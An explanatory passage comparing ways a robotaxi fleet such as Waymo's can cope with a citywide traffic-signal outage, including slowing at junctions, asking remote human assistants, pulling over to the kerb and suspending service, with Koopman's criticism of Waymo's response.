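Driving the last 100 metres before the junction at 6 m/s instead of 12 adds only about eight seconds, and it gives the predictor more time to detect whether other cars are braking. Slowing down suits a hidden signal better than a dark one, because the car must stop at a dark signal anyway, while an unnecessary stop at a hidden signal could surprise the driver behind. Many cars slowing at once would lengthen journeys but would not leave cars stopped in the junction.

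Asking a human assistant is the best choice for an odd scene that affects one car, such as an officer whose gestures the software cannot interpret, because the assistant may recognise the situation from the camera images in seconds. It is the worst of the four options in a citywide failure, because the number of people on duty limits how many cars they can help. In the invented fleet above, doubling the staff would remove the backlog when cars ask at one signal in four, but on ordinary days the company would be paying most of them to wait. Where the car waits matters as much as how long, because a car stopped for ten minutes in the junction may hold up a fire engine, whereas the same wait at the kerb is a nuisance to the passenger.

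Pulling over takes a car out of traffic, and Waymo eventually did this with its whole fleet. It directed the cars to park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles. At six metres each, 300 cars need 1.8 kilometres of free kerb, which is hard to find in a dense city. A car in the middle of a block may also have to cross several more dark junctions to reach a space, so it still needs the four-way-stop rule.

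The practical argument for Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service sooner is that, early in an outage, kerbs are still free, streets are open and human assistants have time to answer. But suspending too readily would strand passengers in every short power cut. A company could limit this by first refusing new trips in the affected district while letting cars there finish their current trips, and ordering them to park only if the queue for human help starts to grow.
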